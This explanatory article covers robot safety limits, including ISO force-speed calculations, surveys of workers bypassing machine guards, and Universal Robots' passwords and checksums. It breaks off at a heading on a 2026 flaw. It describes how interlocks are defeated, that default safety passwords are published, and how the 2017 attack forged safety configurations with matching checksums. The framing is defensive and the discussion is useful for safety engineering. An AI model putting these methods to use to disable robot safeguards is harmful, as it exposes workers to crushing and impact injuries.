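# Configurable safety limits in robots and how they come to be switched off

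## How a robot's safety limits are set and who may change them

Robots that work near people have safety limits, which are numbers or boundaries meant to keep them from injuring anyone. A factory arm has a top speed and a maximum force, a warehouse transport robot slows or stops when a person steps into a zone around it, and some drones will not take off near an airport. A robot's limits and its safety inputs (emergency-stop buttons, gate switches, scanners) make up its safety configuration. No single configuration suits every job, so manufacturers make the limits adjustable. If one person can adjust a limit, someone else may be able to loosen it or turn it off.

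A typical robot arm's safety limit is a number, such as half a metre per second, with a mechanism that stops the arm above that number. The arm has no instruction to do no harm and no means of recognising harm. According to Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, the working definition of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is that a robot is safe when it can operate within limits on force, speed, energy or space that reduce the risk to people to an acceptable level. They also point out that, oddly, a robot nobody ever switches on meets this definition perfectly, and that it is unclear what a stationary robot could do to stay "safe" when a person runs into it.

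Safety functions enforce a robot's limits. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of the German accident insurers, defines a safety function as a function of a machine whose failure can immediately increase the risk, a definition it takes from the machinery standard EN ISO 12100. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the first part of the industrial-robot standard ISO 10218, lists many safety functions, including the emergency stop, the monitoring of speed limits, limits on stopping time and stopping distance, and interlocks. An interlock blocks a hazardous movement until a condition is met, such as a gate being closed.

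### The controller that moves the robot and the controller that stops it

The main controller plans the robot's path and sends commands to the motors. Its software is complicated, programmers change it often, and nobody can promise that it is free of errors. Many robots therefore have a separate safety controller, a computer built to a reliability standard, which runs the safety functions and can cut power to the motors. The idea dates back to at least 1986, when Jones described a safety monitor as an additional control device for emergency stops and for limits on speed and force, according to *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020).

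*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a mobile transport robot whose laser scanners measure the distance to nearby objects. The scanners feed a safety controller, which cuts the motor power if anything comes too close. The safety controller needs no information about where the robot is going or why. The main controller may still be commanding full speed ahead, but the wheels do not turn without power. The robot is then in its safe state, the condition a machine falls back to when something is wrong. For an arm or a cart, this usually means standing still without power, but a drone in flight cannot simply cut its power, because it would fall.

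According to *Functional safety*, by the safety-controls vendor Pilz, manufacturers estimate how likely each component of a safety controller is to fail dangerously, consider those probabilities together, and require a more reliable controller the worse the possible injury and the longer people are exposed. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the earlier robot standards set one reliability level for all safety-related controls, while the new ones set a default level for each safety function, which a designer may replace if a thorough risk assessment justifies it.

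A robot falls back to its safe state in response to a fault. Raising the speed limit in a safety controller from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s does not cause a fault, so it does not trigger the safe state. The controller enforces the new limit as reliably as it enforced the old one.

### Why the limits are adjustable, and who adjusts them

A robot's safety limits are hard to fix at the factory because the danger depends mostly on what the robot does and holds. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the second part of ISO 10218, contrasts handling a small harmful load, a hot metal bolt, with handling a large harmless one, a box of paper tissues. The same arm could carry either. A new gripper changes the arm's reach and the shape of whatever might strike a person, and a new workpiece changes the weight. For the same reason, the standard no longer contains the term "collaborative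 robot". Only an application, meaning the robot with its tool, workpiece and program, can qualify as collaborative.

ISO 10218 divides the work mainly between the manufacturer and the integrator, the company that installs a robot for a particular task. The first part of the standard covers the robot as it leaves the manufacturer, when ISO classes it as partly completed machinery. The manufacturer builds the safety functions and decides which limits the customer can change and by how much. The second part covers the finished installation. The integrator assesses the risks and sets the safety limits, enters the weight of the load and the position of the tool, draws the zones and chooses the speeds. The integrator then has to check that the settings work as assumed in the risk assessment.

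After that, the employer becomes responsible for safety. *An OSHA View on Robot Safety* (Price and Marcinko, 2022), a presentation by two officials of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, cites the general duty of every American employer to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards. *OSHA Updates the Safety Guidance for Industrial Robots*, by the law firm Orr & Reno, adds that the employer is responsible for training and testing and must make sure that the integrator delivered a safe system. An operator who loads parts and presses start ordinarily does not need to change the safety configuration.

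Maintenance engineers need to bypass some of the protection. For example, an engineer may have to stand inside the fence while the arm moves to find out why it drops parts. Jones recommended separate safety measures for each mode of operation (teaching the robot a movement, normal work and maintenance). The current standard has clauses on operating modes, on overriding protective devices and on muting. Muting is the temporary suspension of a protective device during a known step, such as a pallet passing through a light barrier.

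In a small firm, one person can hold all these roles. Under BSI's text, the user of a robot can also be its integrator or supplier. A workshop owner who buys an arm, bolts it to a bench and sets the speed has nobody later in the process to catch a mistake. ISO 10218 does not cover consumer products or service robots in public places.

### What a speed limit means for a human chest

The limits for a robot that may touch people come from measurements of pain. In 2016 ISO published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that supplements ISO 10218. It gives a maximum force for each region of the body and a formula for converting that force into a speed. Zanella and colleagues trace the forces in large part to a project at the University of Mainz, where researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the onset of pain. Those tests used slow, sustained pressure.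 The specification at least doubles the limit for impacts shorter than half a second, because tissue tolerates brief loads better.

The formula treats a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The robot has an effective mass m_R, the part of its mass that takes part in the impact, and moves at speed v towards a body part of effective mass m_H, which is at rest. Flesh is the spring, with stiffness k. As the spring compresses, the robot slows and the body part picks up speed until both move together. At that instant the compression is greatest, and so is the force. Conservation of momentum fixes the shared speed at m_R·v/(m_R + m_H), and the moving masses have by then lost kinetic energy equal to ½μv², where

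μ = (1/m_H + 1/m_R)⁻¹.

That energy is now in the spring, and a spring under force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk).

*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the standard's values for the chest, which are a sustained force limit of 140 N, a stiffness (k) of 25 N/mm and an effective mass of 40 kg. The limit for a brief impact is twice the sustained limit, or 280 N. If the robot's effective mass is 15 kg, the reduced mass of robot and chest (μ) is 10.9 kg, and the impact force is √(μk), or about 522 N, for each metre per second of speed. The robot may therefore move at up to 280/522, or about 0.54 m/s, a slow stroll. At 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk, the force is about 780 N. The impact energy grows with the square of the speed, from about 1.6 joules at 0.54 m/s to about 12 joules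 at 1.5 m/s.

The formula does not predict what 780 N would do to a person. The limits mark the onset of pain, which comes before injury, so there is a margin between 280 N and injury. The size of that margin is poorly known because, as Zanella and colleagues note, accurate data on mild injuries in living people are largely unavailable.

The permissible speed depends heavily on which part of the body the robot could hit. The last column below applies the formula to the same 15 kg robot, with the sustained force doubled.

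| Body region | Sustained force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Permissible speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.54 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.67 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.30 |

The speed limit is lowest for the lower leg because a standing person cannot pull it back, so the specification includes the full weight of the body in the calculation. An integrator who assumes that only hands will enter the robot's path can justify a speed more than four times the limit for a shin.

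The robot's own mass is a rougher figure. Under ISO/TS 15066, it is half the mass of the moving parts plus the full mass of the load, so an arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg. If the load rises to 10 kg and nobody updates the settings, the old speed of 0.54 m/s produces about 310 N on the chest, which is over the limit. Even the mass of the moving parts can be hard to get. In their 2022 paper *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues found reliable joint masses from the manufacturer for only one of the four commercial robots they worked with.

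The half-mass rule is often too cautious, as Zanella and colleagues report, but in some arm positions it is not cautious enough. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), the speeds it allows exceed the force limits when the robot is heavy. Padding can let a robot move faster than the formula allows. In the experiments of *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022), an arm with a touch-sensitive soft skin wired to its emergency stop could move at 0.45 m/s, while the formula allowed 0.13 m/s for a trapped body part.

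The method is weakest for trapped body parts. A hand that lies against a table cannot recoil, so its effective mass becomes practically infinite, and μ rises from 0.58 kg to the robot's full 15 kg. The permissible speed then drops from 1.35 to 0.26 m/s, or to 0.13 m/s if the limit for sustained force applies. Kirschner and colleagues showed that the specification leaves open which figure is right, because it separates the two kinds of contact sometimes by duration and sometimes by whether the person can recoil. Many modern arms back away as soon as they detect a collision, so a hit on a trapped hand is both brief and constrained. Two competent integrators could therefore follow the same document, without tampering with anything, and set speeds that differ by a factor of five or ten.

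The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 absorbed most of ISO/TS 15066. The contact limits are now in Annex M of its second part, and Zanella and colleagues confirm that the method is unchanged. The annex is "informative", ISO's term for guidance that is not a requirement, but the body of the standard does have clauses on force-limited applications and on checking the biomechanical limits. The robot maker Universal Robots writes in *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit* that it expects ISO/TS 15066 to become a standard of its own eventually.

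### Four routes to a hazardous mode

A hazardous mode is any operating state in which the safety limits are off or looser than the task allows. A robot can enter one through permitted use, a user bypassing the limits, a developer setting or an intrusion.

Permitted use covers the maintenance and teaching modes that the manufacturer provides. In these modes, the person inside the fence knows that the protection is weaker and has other measures to rely on, such as low speed and a hand-held switch that stops the arm when released. But Gleirscher and colleagues list programming, maintenance and teaching among the situations in which a robot can trap a worker against a wall or another machine. The risk grows if someone leaves the mode on after the job is done.

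Users often bypass a safety function without changing its configuration. In 1981 Kenji Urada, a worker at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Japan, died when a robot pinned him against another machine. According to factory officials, cited in *Robot Hazards* (Alzola Kirschgens, Zamalloa Ugarte and colleagues, 2018), unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power, but Urada had apparently jumped over it, so the interlock did not stop the robot. Pilz names slowed production as a common motive for tampering with safety devices.

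A developer setting is a control that the maker's own engineers use and that stays in the shipped product, hidden from ordinary users. Engineers use it to test prototypes before all the sensors are fitted and to see how a machine behaves beyond its normal limits. The setting still works after the product is sold, so an owner who learns of it can use it too.

Intrusion is when someone changes the limits without permission, often over a network. Older industrial robots had no outside connections, so their designers had little reason to worry about this. Zhu and colleagues argue that an attacker can now reach many of the required safety functions remotely. Alzola Kirschgens and colleagues, who work for a robot-security company and so have an interest in the question, report that the networks inside robots often lack even a simple check of who is sending a command. Intrusion also fits badly into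 the usual safety calculation, in which engineers multiply the likelihood of a hazard by its severity. They can estimate how often a worn relay will fail, but the likelihood of an attack is harder to estimate because the intruder chooses when to act.

Who can change a safety configuration depends on a few ordinary computing tools. A password admits anyone who knows it, including a colleague who finds it written down. A checksum is a short number computed from data to detect accidental changes, but someone who changes the data deliberately can usually compute a new one. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it shows who approved the data and that nobody has altered it since. A firewall is a device or program that allows or blocks network traffic according to rules that an administrator sets. Firmware is the software stored in a device that runs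 its hardware. It often carries out the password and signature checks, so anyone who can replace the firmware may be able to remove those checks.

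## Guards bypassed by workers: the German survey of 2006

A worker can defeat a safety function without a password or access to firmware. If the switch on a gate registers "closed" while the gate is open, the robot behind it keeps running. The German accident insurers began a two-year study of the metalworking industry in 2003, when their inspectors were reporting more and more severe accidents of this kind. HVBG, their federation at the time and a predecessor of DGUV, published the results in 2006.

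*Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Bypassing of protective devices on machinery"; Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) defined manipulation as making a protective device ineffective by any means, so that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without necessary protection. Both missing fence panels and altered software counted. The machines in the survey were mostly machining centres, presses, lathes and milling machines rather than robots, but robot cells have the same kinds of fences, gates and gate switches.

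### Where the 37% comes from

The first of the study's two questionnaires asked 940 people for their general impression of the problem. About 65% of them were the insurers' inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest were other participants in the insurers' training courses. On average they estimated that workers had permanently or temporarily bypassed just under 37% of protective devices. They also attributed nearly a quarter of accidents at machines to bypassing, and thought that about a third of companies tolerated it.

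These figures are respondents' estimates, written into blank spaces on a form, and nobody counted the guards. The project team had considered a full count but rejected it because the metalworking insurers alone covered some 133,000 companies. Accident statistics could not be used to check the estimates, since they did not record whether someone had bypassed a guard. The company safety specialists, who probably knew their own machines best, gave a lower estimate of just under a third. Later accounts often treat the estimated share as a measurement. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) states that the study "has shown" a share of around 37%, and the International Social Security Association (ISSA) also repeats the figure as a finding.

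The second questionnaire dealt with 202 actual machines. Inspectors filled it in, together with the operator if possible, when they found a bypassed device on a routine visit or an employee pointed one out. Every machine in the sample had a bypassed device, so the sample cannot show how common bypassing is, but it is better evidence of how and why people do it. Accidents had happened at 27 of the machines and near-accidents at 13. Apfeld and colleagues caution that bypassing was not necessarily the only cause. Without a comparison group of machines whose devices had not been bypassed, nobody can work out how much bypassing added to the risk.

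Most of the bypasses were crude. Of 126 descriptions, 92 involved the switch that detects whether a guard is closed and only four involved software, although inspectors would also have noticed a tampered switch much more easily than a changed program. A bypass took 12 minutes on average, and the respondents thought workers could quickly undo 90% of them. Even so, in 69% of cases the bypass stayed in place when the machine went back to automatic production. Manufacturers of these switches told the team in confidence that they sold far more actuators (the parts on the door that operate the switches) than switches.

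### Why workers do it

The 940 respondents most often cited time as the reason for bypassing guards. Faster work, pressure to perform and higher output made up 43% of their answers. Of the operators of the 202 machines, about a quarter named faster work or higher productivity as the benefit, and a similar share wanted to see what the machine was doing. In about 9% of cases the process could not run without the bypass.

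Few operators thought they were taking a serious risk. On a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), they rated the danger from the bypass at 2.53 on average, while the inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.23. Apfeld and colleagues attribute the gap to experience, because a worker who has often reached past an open guard without injury concludes that nothing will happen. Nearly 60% of the respondents reported that the company tolerated bypassing, and 14% that it expected operators to do it. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the guard.

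Many of the machines also had no safe way to do the job. Workers had bypassed 82 of them for tasks outside normal production, such as setting-up and changing tools, and 63 of those 82 had no safe provision for the task. For automatic operation the figure was 60 out of 100. (An earlier chapter of the same study puts the share without a safe provision at only 30 to 40%, and does not explain the difference.)

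For example, the operator of a milling machine built in 2001 finished large moulds to an accuracy of a hundredth of a millimetre. He first had to steer the cutter by hand to a starting point inside a recess, which he could not see through the window in the closed door. With the door open, the machine's set-up mode allowed at most 50 revolutions per minute, but the cutter needed at least 5,000 or it would break on touching the metal. The operator therefore left an actuator permanently in the door switch, so that the machine ran at full speed with the door open. The machine as supplied complied with the European standard for machining centres, but this job was impossible in its set-up mode.

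Other sources also link bypassing to poor design. In Britain, a two-year Health and Safety Laboratory project identified poor machine design as a major influence on operators of computer-controlled machine tools, according to *Report why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*. *Playing Dangerously with Fire* (Hofmann, 2022), written with DGUV, attributes most bypassing to deficiencies in the machine's protective concept. In *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, Tomei (2012) recalls at least two machines that became unusable because of the protective devices installed on them. Drone pilots who remove flight limits to finish a job have a similar motive.

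Of the 100 machines bypassed in automatic operation, 40 had safe provisions for manual work, so poor design does not explain every case. Workers often bypassed the guards on these machines because the guards slowed them down or blocked their view.

### The survey of 2020 to 2022

DGUV's research institute repeated the survey online, this time in all industries. According to DGUV's *Aktuelle Zahlen zum Manipulationsgeschehen* ("Current figures on bypassing"), published in February 2024, 839 people took part, about 70% of them safety specialists. They estimated that workers bypass guards on 27.2% of machines, 17.2% temporarily and 10% permanently. Permanent bypasses are especially dangerous because they also threaten people who do not know about them.

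The fall from 37% to 27.2% is weak evidence of improvement. The first figure is a share of devices and the second is a share of machines, and a machine with four guards counts as bypassed if workers bypass one of them. The surveys also covered different industries. The closest match to the 2006 sample is the wood and metal sector, where the new estimate is 29.6%. DGUV recruited participants through trade fairs, seminars, magazines and social media, so people interested in the subject may be over-represented. More than half of the participants came from large companies, where the estimate was 23.1%, compared with 37.1% in firms with fewer than 50 employees, so a sample with more small firms would have produced a higher average. Still, 57.3% of respondents believed that bypassing had become less common over ten years, while 18.5% believed it had become more common.

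The tasks for which workers bypassed guards had hardly changed. Respondents named fault-finding most often (63.3%), followed by setting-up (52.1%) and repair (51.1%). Just over half knew of a case in which a supervisor had been aware of a bypass. Where supervisors had tolerated one, respondents estimated that 33% of machines were bypassed, against 22.9% elsewhere, and 36.8% of respondents reported an accident caused by bypassing, against 17.9% elsewhere. Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, an information sheet on the same survey, concludes that supervisors are the best protection until every workplace has guards that are easy to use and hard to defeat. That is plausible, but respondents who know the shop floor well will tend to report more bypasses, more accidents and more supervisors who tolerated bypassing, which may explain part of the correlation.

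Neither survey is a reliable basis for an accident total. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows occupational risks, reports about 10,000 injuries a year from bypassed devices and links the number to the new survey. But that survey asked only whether an accident had ever happened, not how many had. A quarter of respondents said one had.

### ISO 14119: the motive first, then the switch

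ISO 14119 is the international standard for interlocks on guards. The third and current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced the 2013 edition. BSI's *Safety of machinery* is the European version, with an amendment dated 2026. The standard covers defeat "in a reasonably foreseeable manner", meaning by methods a designer could expect a worker to try. In the draft of the 2024 edition (ISO, 2021), the clause on defeat is headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat interlocking devices". Measures that make defeat harder come later in that clause, as "additional measures".

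The designer first assesses the incentive by listing every task in the machine's life, including cleaning and fault-finding, and checking whether a worker can do each one with the interlock working. If so, the designer then establishes what the worker would gain by defeating it. The 2006 questionnaire is a good guide to the possible gains, which include a better view, a faster pace, less walking, less effort and fewer interruptions. It also included a question about whether the machine loses its reference position when the guard stops it, in which case the worker has to restart it every time someone opens the gate.

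Next, the designer removes the incentive to bypass the guard. A larger window or a camera may let the worker see the work from outside, and an adjustment screw outside the fence lets the worker adjust the machine without going in. A light curtain, which stops the machine when someone breaks its beams, can replace a door that workers would otherwise have to open and close hundreds of times a day. In the newer DGUV survey, 45.4% of respondents reported that workers often or constantly bypassed movable guards such as doors, but only 14.9% reported this for devices such as light barriers. If a task can only be done inside the fence, the machine needs a suitable operating mode for it.

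The designer makes the interlock harder to defeat only if an incentive to bypass it remains. One way is to mount the switch where workers cannot see or reach it and fasten it with screws that turn only one way. Apfeld and colleagues note that manufacturers dislike this because it complicates assembly and repair.

Coding is another measure. A gate switch responds to an actuator on the moving gate, and if all actuators of a model are alike, any spare will work. A coded switch accepts only an actuator with the right code. The 2013 edition of the standard defined three levels by the number of codes available:

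| Coding level | Available codes | Effect on spare actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 to 9 | A spare of the same model may well fit |
| Medium | 10 to 1,000 | A random spare is unlikely to fit |
| High | More than 1,000 | A random spare almost never fits |

High coding does not stop a worker from bypassing the guard with the gate's own actuator, the most frequent method in the 2006 sample, so the actuator also needs to be permanently fastened. In a trapped-key system, a key opens the gate and comes free only when the machine is off. The 2021 draft has separate clauses on coding, retaining and copying these keys.

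The machine's control can also monitor the switch. If workers must open a gate to load each part, and the control has counted fifty parts without detecting an opening, something is wrong with the switch and the control can stop the machine. This works only if the operator cannot change that part of the program.

The order of the steps matters because a worker who needs to bypass a guard will look for another way if one is blocked. Apfeld and colleagues expect that, as long as a machine can run only with its guards defeated, extra obstacles will only change how workers defeat them. Frank Schuhmann, responsible for safety at the German company Meissner, told them in an interview that a determined employee can defeat any safety technology. He wanted machine manufacturers to provide better operating modes, and wanted nothing further from the makers of safety devices.

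### A robot cell that someone has to watch

Suppose a robot arm in a fenced cell sometimes drops a part, and an engineer has to stand near the gripper to find out why. Opening the gate stops the arm, so the engineer tapes over the gate switch to make it register as closed, and walks in while the arm works at, say, 2 m/s. If the arm moves towards the engineer unexpectedly, it covers a metre in the half-second or so that a person needs to react. With the 15 kg effective mass used earlier, a blow to the chest would reach about 1,040 N, against a limit of 280 N. A colleague outside may not know that anyone is in the cell. If the tape is still there next week, someone else may open the gate expecting the arm to stop.

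A key-selected maintenance mode gives the engineer the same access. When the engineer turns a key on the mode selector, the safety controller allows movement with the gate open, but only at low speed and while the engineer holds an enabling switch. ISO 10218 caps this reduced speed at 250 mm/s. At that speed, the arm covers about 12 cm in half a second, and the same blow to the chest comes to about 130 N. The enabling switch usually has three positions. The arm moves only in the middle one and stops if the engineer lets go or squeezes hard, because people may do either when frightened. If the engineer takes the key into the cell, nobody outside can switch the cell back to automatic operation. Turning the key back afterwards restores the gate interlock.

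But the mode has to suit the fault. If the part slips only under the acceleration of full-speed movement, it will stay in the gripper at 250 mm/s, and the engineer has as much reason to use the tape as the mould-maker had at 50 revolutions per minute. A camera near the gripper or a well-placed window would let the engineer watch from outside at full speed. An enabling switch also takes up a hand. Apfeld and colleagues found that a worker smoothing a part on a lathe with an emery board needs both hands for the board and so cannot hold a switch.

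For such cases, some machine-tool standards allow "process observation", a mode with most guards off and no enabling switch. The operator of the milling machine wanted this mode. Apfeld and colleagues would permit it only where nothing else works, because workers often used it for jobs that did not need it.

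## Universal Robots arms: a password and a checksum

A robot arm that shares its workspace with people often has no fence or gate switch, so it relies mainly on the limits in its safety configuration. On the arms of Universal Robots, a Danish manufacturer, a password controls who can change those limits, and a checksum lets staff see whether anyone has. Both help against mistakes and casual changes, but much less against someone who takes over the robot's computer, as researchers demonstrated in 2017. A flaw that the company disclosed in May 2026 gives an intruder that kind of control.

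### What an integrator can set

The integrator can limit the arm's speed, its force and power, its momentum and the direction in which its tool points. According to IOActive, the security firm behind the 2017 demonstration, a force limit reduces how hard the arm clamps a trapped person, a momentum limit makes collisions milder by slowing the arm, and a limit on the tool's direction can keep a sharp edge from pointing at the operator. Momentum is mass times speed, so the 15 kg robot from the earlier calculation has about 8 kg·m/s at 0.54 m/s and 22.5 kg·m/s at 1.5 m/s. Under a fixed momentum limit, an arm with a heavier load has to move more slowly, which a speed limit alone would not require.

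Safety planes are invisible walls the arm must not cross. According to Universal Robots' *UR5e User Manual* (2022), the screen shows a nearby plane in yellow and black, with an arrow towards the permitted side, and turns it red when the tool has crossed it or is about to. Trigger planes switch the arm between sets of limits instead of stopping it. The three sets are normal, reduced, and a recovery set for moving the arm back after it has broken a limit. An integrator could therefore allow full speed next to the machine the arm loads and reduced speed on the side where people walk.

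Emergency-stop buttons, scanners and enabling switches connect to safety inputs on the control box. Some inputs have a fixed function, and the integrator assigns functions to the others. An emergency stop brings the arm to a controlled halt and then removes the power. If the arm exceeds a safety limit, the safety system cuts the power at once.

According to Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*, each safety function meets Performance Level d, the second highest of the five reliability levels in the standard EN ISO 13849-1. At that level, engineers expect less than one dangerous failure per million hours. That figure covers component faults, not wrong settings. The company warns that using limits other than those from the risk assessment can expose people to hazards. The safety system also does not monitor the tool at the end of the arm, so a gripper that could crush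 fingers needs its own protection.

### A default password that anyone can look up

Anyone at the control screen can see the limits, but changing them requires the safety password. Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration*, a page of the manual for its newer PolyScope X software, describes the procedure. A user opens the safety screen, enters the password and taps a button to make all the settings editable. The settings lock again when the user taps a second button or leaves the menu. Nothing in the procedure locks them if the user walks away with the menu open.

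The procedure has no step for cutting power to the arm, and the page does not specify whether the software cuts it while the settings are unlocked. With the older PolyScope 5 software, the robot restarts to apply the safety configuration from a newly loaded installation file, so limits loaded this way do not change during a movement.

The same manual page prints the default password. A default is practical because the integrator needs to get into the settings on the first day, and an owner who forgets a private password may be locked out. In *How to Set Your Robot's Passwords (PolyScope 5)*, Ayers lists the three defaults that the supplier Hirebotics gives its customers' arms, for the administrator, the operator and the safety settings. Ayers advises customers who change them to keep a copy, because Hirebotics cannot reset them. That advice is sensible, but it also gives a busy workshop a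 reason to keep the defaults.

A default password prevents accidental changes but does little to stop a worker who wants the arm to run faster and is willing to search for the manual. Mobile robots from the Danish maker MiR have had the same weakness. According to IOActive, the integrator's duties include using the safety password to prevent users from modifying the safety measures, and a password that anyone can look up does not fulfil that duty. Manufacturers could avoid the problem by giving each robot its own password, or by keeping the arm from moving until the integrator has chosen one.

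When several people share even a good safety password, nobody can tell afterwards which of them raised a limit. In *Cobots vs. Hackers*, Dodds (2026) reports that Universal Robots plans to add separate rights for different users and a log of their actions to its security certification for PolyScope X by 2027.

### What the checksum is for

The robot's software computes a checksum from the safety configuration and displays it. Raising a speed limit from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s changes the checksum, though the arm looks the same from the outside. According to IOActive, integrators commonly write the approved checksum on a note and attach it to the hardware, so a worker can compare the note with the screen before approaching the arm.

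Other equipment can also make the comparison. Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* describes an add-on that lets external hardware monitor the checksum, and warns that changed safety settings could make a site fail a compliance audit. MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists the correct checksums for one of the company's mobile robots, which gives owners a reference outside the robot.

The robot manufacturer ABB combines the checksum with a record of approval. According to ABB's *Product manual* for one of its arms, a safety technician validates the configuration and signs a report, and the person responsible for safety then sets the configuration's status to "Locked". If someone runs the robot in automatic mode with the configuration unlocked, a warning appears, which helps catch a setting that somebody changed during a repair and forgot to have approved.

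### The demonstration of 2017

In 2017 IOActive published a short report on nearly 50 flaws that its researchers had found in robots from six manufacturers. A few months later, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo Remote Hacking of Industrial Cobots*, Cesar Cerrudo, the firm's chief technology officer, and Lucas Apa, a senior consultant, released details of an attack on Universal Robots arms. The attack combined six flaws and affected the UR3, UR5 and UR10.

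Some of the robot's network services did not check who was sending them commands. A programming error in another service let an outsider run commands on the robot's computer with full rights. From there, the researchers could change the general safety limits, the limits on individual joints, the safety planes and the safety inputs, which disabled the emergency buttons and sensors. They did not need the safety password, because it protects the settings screen and they changed the stored configuration directly.

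They also gave the altered configuration the same checksum as the original, because they expected integrators to have a note of the old value on the robot. After a restart, the robot ran with new limits and an unchanged checksum. A worker who followed the advice to compare the two values would have found a match, and might have gone closer to the arm because of it.

A separate safety controller does not by itself prevent this kind of attack, because it enforces whatever limits it holds. The researchers did have to take over the computer first, because ordinary requests over the robot's industrial network protocol could not change any safety setting.

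IOActive did part of this work in Universal Robots' simulator, where it ran the real control program from the robot's firmware. The simulator has no motors or physical safety controller, so it can show that the control software accepts a forged configuration, but not how the safety hardware in a real arm would respond. IOActive presents the attack as working on arms in factories. It also sells security testing, so an independent test on a physical arm would have been stronger evidence.

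There is less doubt about the harm the arms could do. IOActive concludes from a study by the École de technologie supérieure in Montreal that even the smaller UR5, moving slowly, has more than enough force to fracture a skull.

IOActive had informed the manufacturers in January 2017. Rethink Robotics, which made the Baxter and Sawyer robots, fixed its flaws in February, but Universal Robots had released no fix by the time IOActive published the details. In 2018 *Universal Robots Robot Controllers*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, described two flaws in the same generation of arms. Built-in credentials could let an intruder reset the controller's passwords, and a network service that Cerrudo and Apa had already reported ran commands from anyone who could reach it. CISA rated the second flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The only remedies Universal Robots recommended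 in the advisory were restrictions on physical and network access, and they included no software update.

The company later added some protection. In an April 2022 statement, reproduced in NIST's *CVE-2018-10633 Detail*, it said that owners of its newer e-Series arms could set their own administrator credentials from software version 5.10 onwards, while the older arms depended on the customer's firewall and on trusted users. Universal Robots' *Secure setup of UR cobots* (2022) recommends changing the default administrator credentials, restricting incoming connections and turning off unused services. These measures make it harder to take over the computer, but they depend on the owner and leave the checksum unchanged.

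### Why a checksum stops accidents but not forgery

A checksum of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values. If somebody mistypes a speed or a cable corrupts the data, the new checksum is practically random, so the chance that it equals the old one is about 1 in 2ⁿ, or 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits. A workshop that makes a few such mistakes a year will almost certainly notice every one.

A forger can compute the checksums of different dangerous configurations until one matches the approved value. There are many to try, because a small change, such as raising the top speed from 1.500 m/s to 1.501 m/s, alters the checksum but leaves the configuration just as dangerous. Finding a match takes about 2ⁿ trials on average for an n-bit checksum, and an ordinary computer can easily manage a million trials per second for a file as small as a safety configuration.

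| Length of checksum | Possible values | Time for 2ⁿ trials at a million per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (4 characters) | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds |
| 32 bits (8 characters) | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes |
| 64 bits (16 characters) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585,000 years |
| 256 bits (64 characters) | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 4 × 10⁶³ years |

The characters in the table are the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F, each standing for four bits. Some robot arms display only four characters. According to *Safety Checksum*, a thread on the Universal Robots forum, the company's arms send their checksum over the network as four bytes, which is 32 bits or eight characters. The protection also depends on how much of the checksum people compare, since a worker who looks at only the first four of eight characters compares only 16 bits.

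Simple checksums can take even less effort to forge than the table suggests, because their designers wanted them to be fast and good at detecting random errors. Suppose a controller's checksum were the sum of all its settings. Someone who raised one setting by 1,000 could keep the checksum the same, without any trials, by lowering an unimportant setting by 1,000.

A cryptographic hash is a checksum with a formula designed to rule out such shortcuts. Nobody can find a match for a 256-bit hash by trial. But an intruder who controls the computer that draws the screen can make the screen show the approved value whatever the configuration contains. Universal Robots' *C203 PolyScope detected a mismatch between the shown and (to be) applied* describes a partial defence. The PolyScope software continuously compares the safety parameters on the screen with those the safety controller is using, and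 reports an error if they differ. This check would not catch a forged configuration that both had loaded, and an intruder with full control of the computer might be able to turn the check off.

A digital signature removes the need to trust the screen. The integrator approves a configuration by using a secret key to compute a code from it, called the signature, and keeps the key away from the robot, for example on a smart card in a safe. The safety controller holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot create one. It checks the signature before accepting new limits and rejects the configuration if the signature does not match. Changing the speed limit from 0.5 to 1.5 m/s invalidates the old signature. Without the secret key, forging a signature of a common modern type takes around 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

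The secret key must be kept off the robot, and the check must not run on the main computer. An intruder who finds the key can sign any configuration, and one who has taken over the main computer can remove a check that runs there. The safety controller also has to reject outdated configurations, because limits that the integrator once signed for a fenced cell would still carry a valid signature after the owner took the fence down. A signature proves only that somebody approved the limits, so a configuration with the wrong speed limit would still be valid if the integrator signed it.

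Signatures also have a practical drawback. If a gripper breaks at night and its replacement needs different limits, production stops until the keyholder arrives. The German surveys suggest that somebody in many workshops would respond by leaving the smart card in the cell. To keep the key safe, an owner therefore has to make sure an authorised person can be reached on every shift.

### The flaw of May 2026

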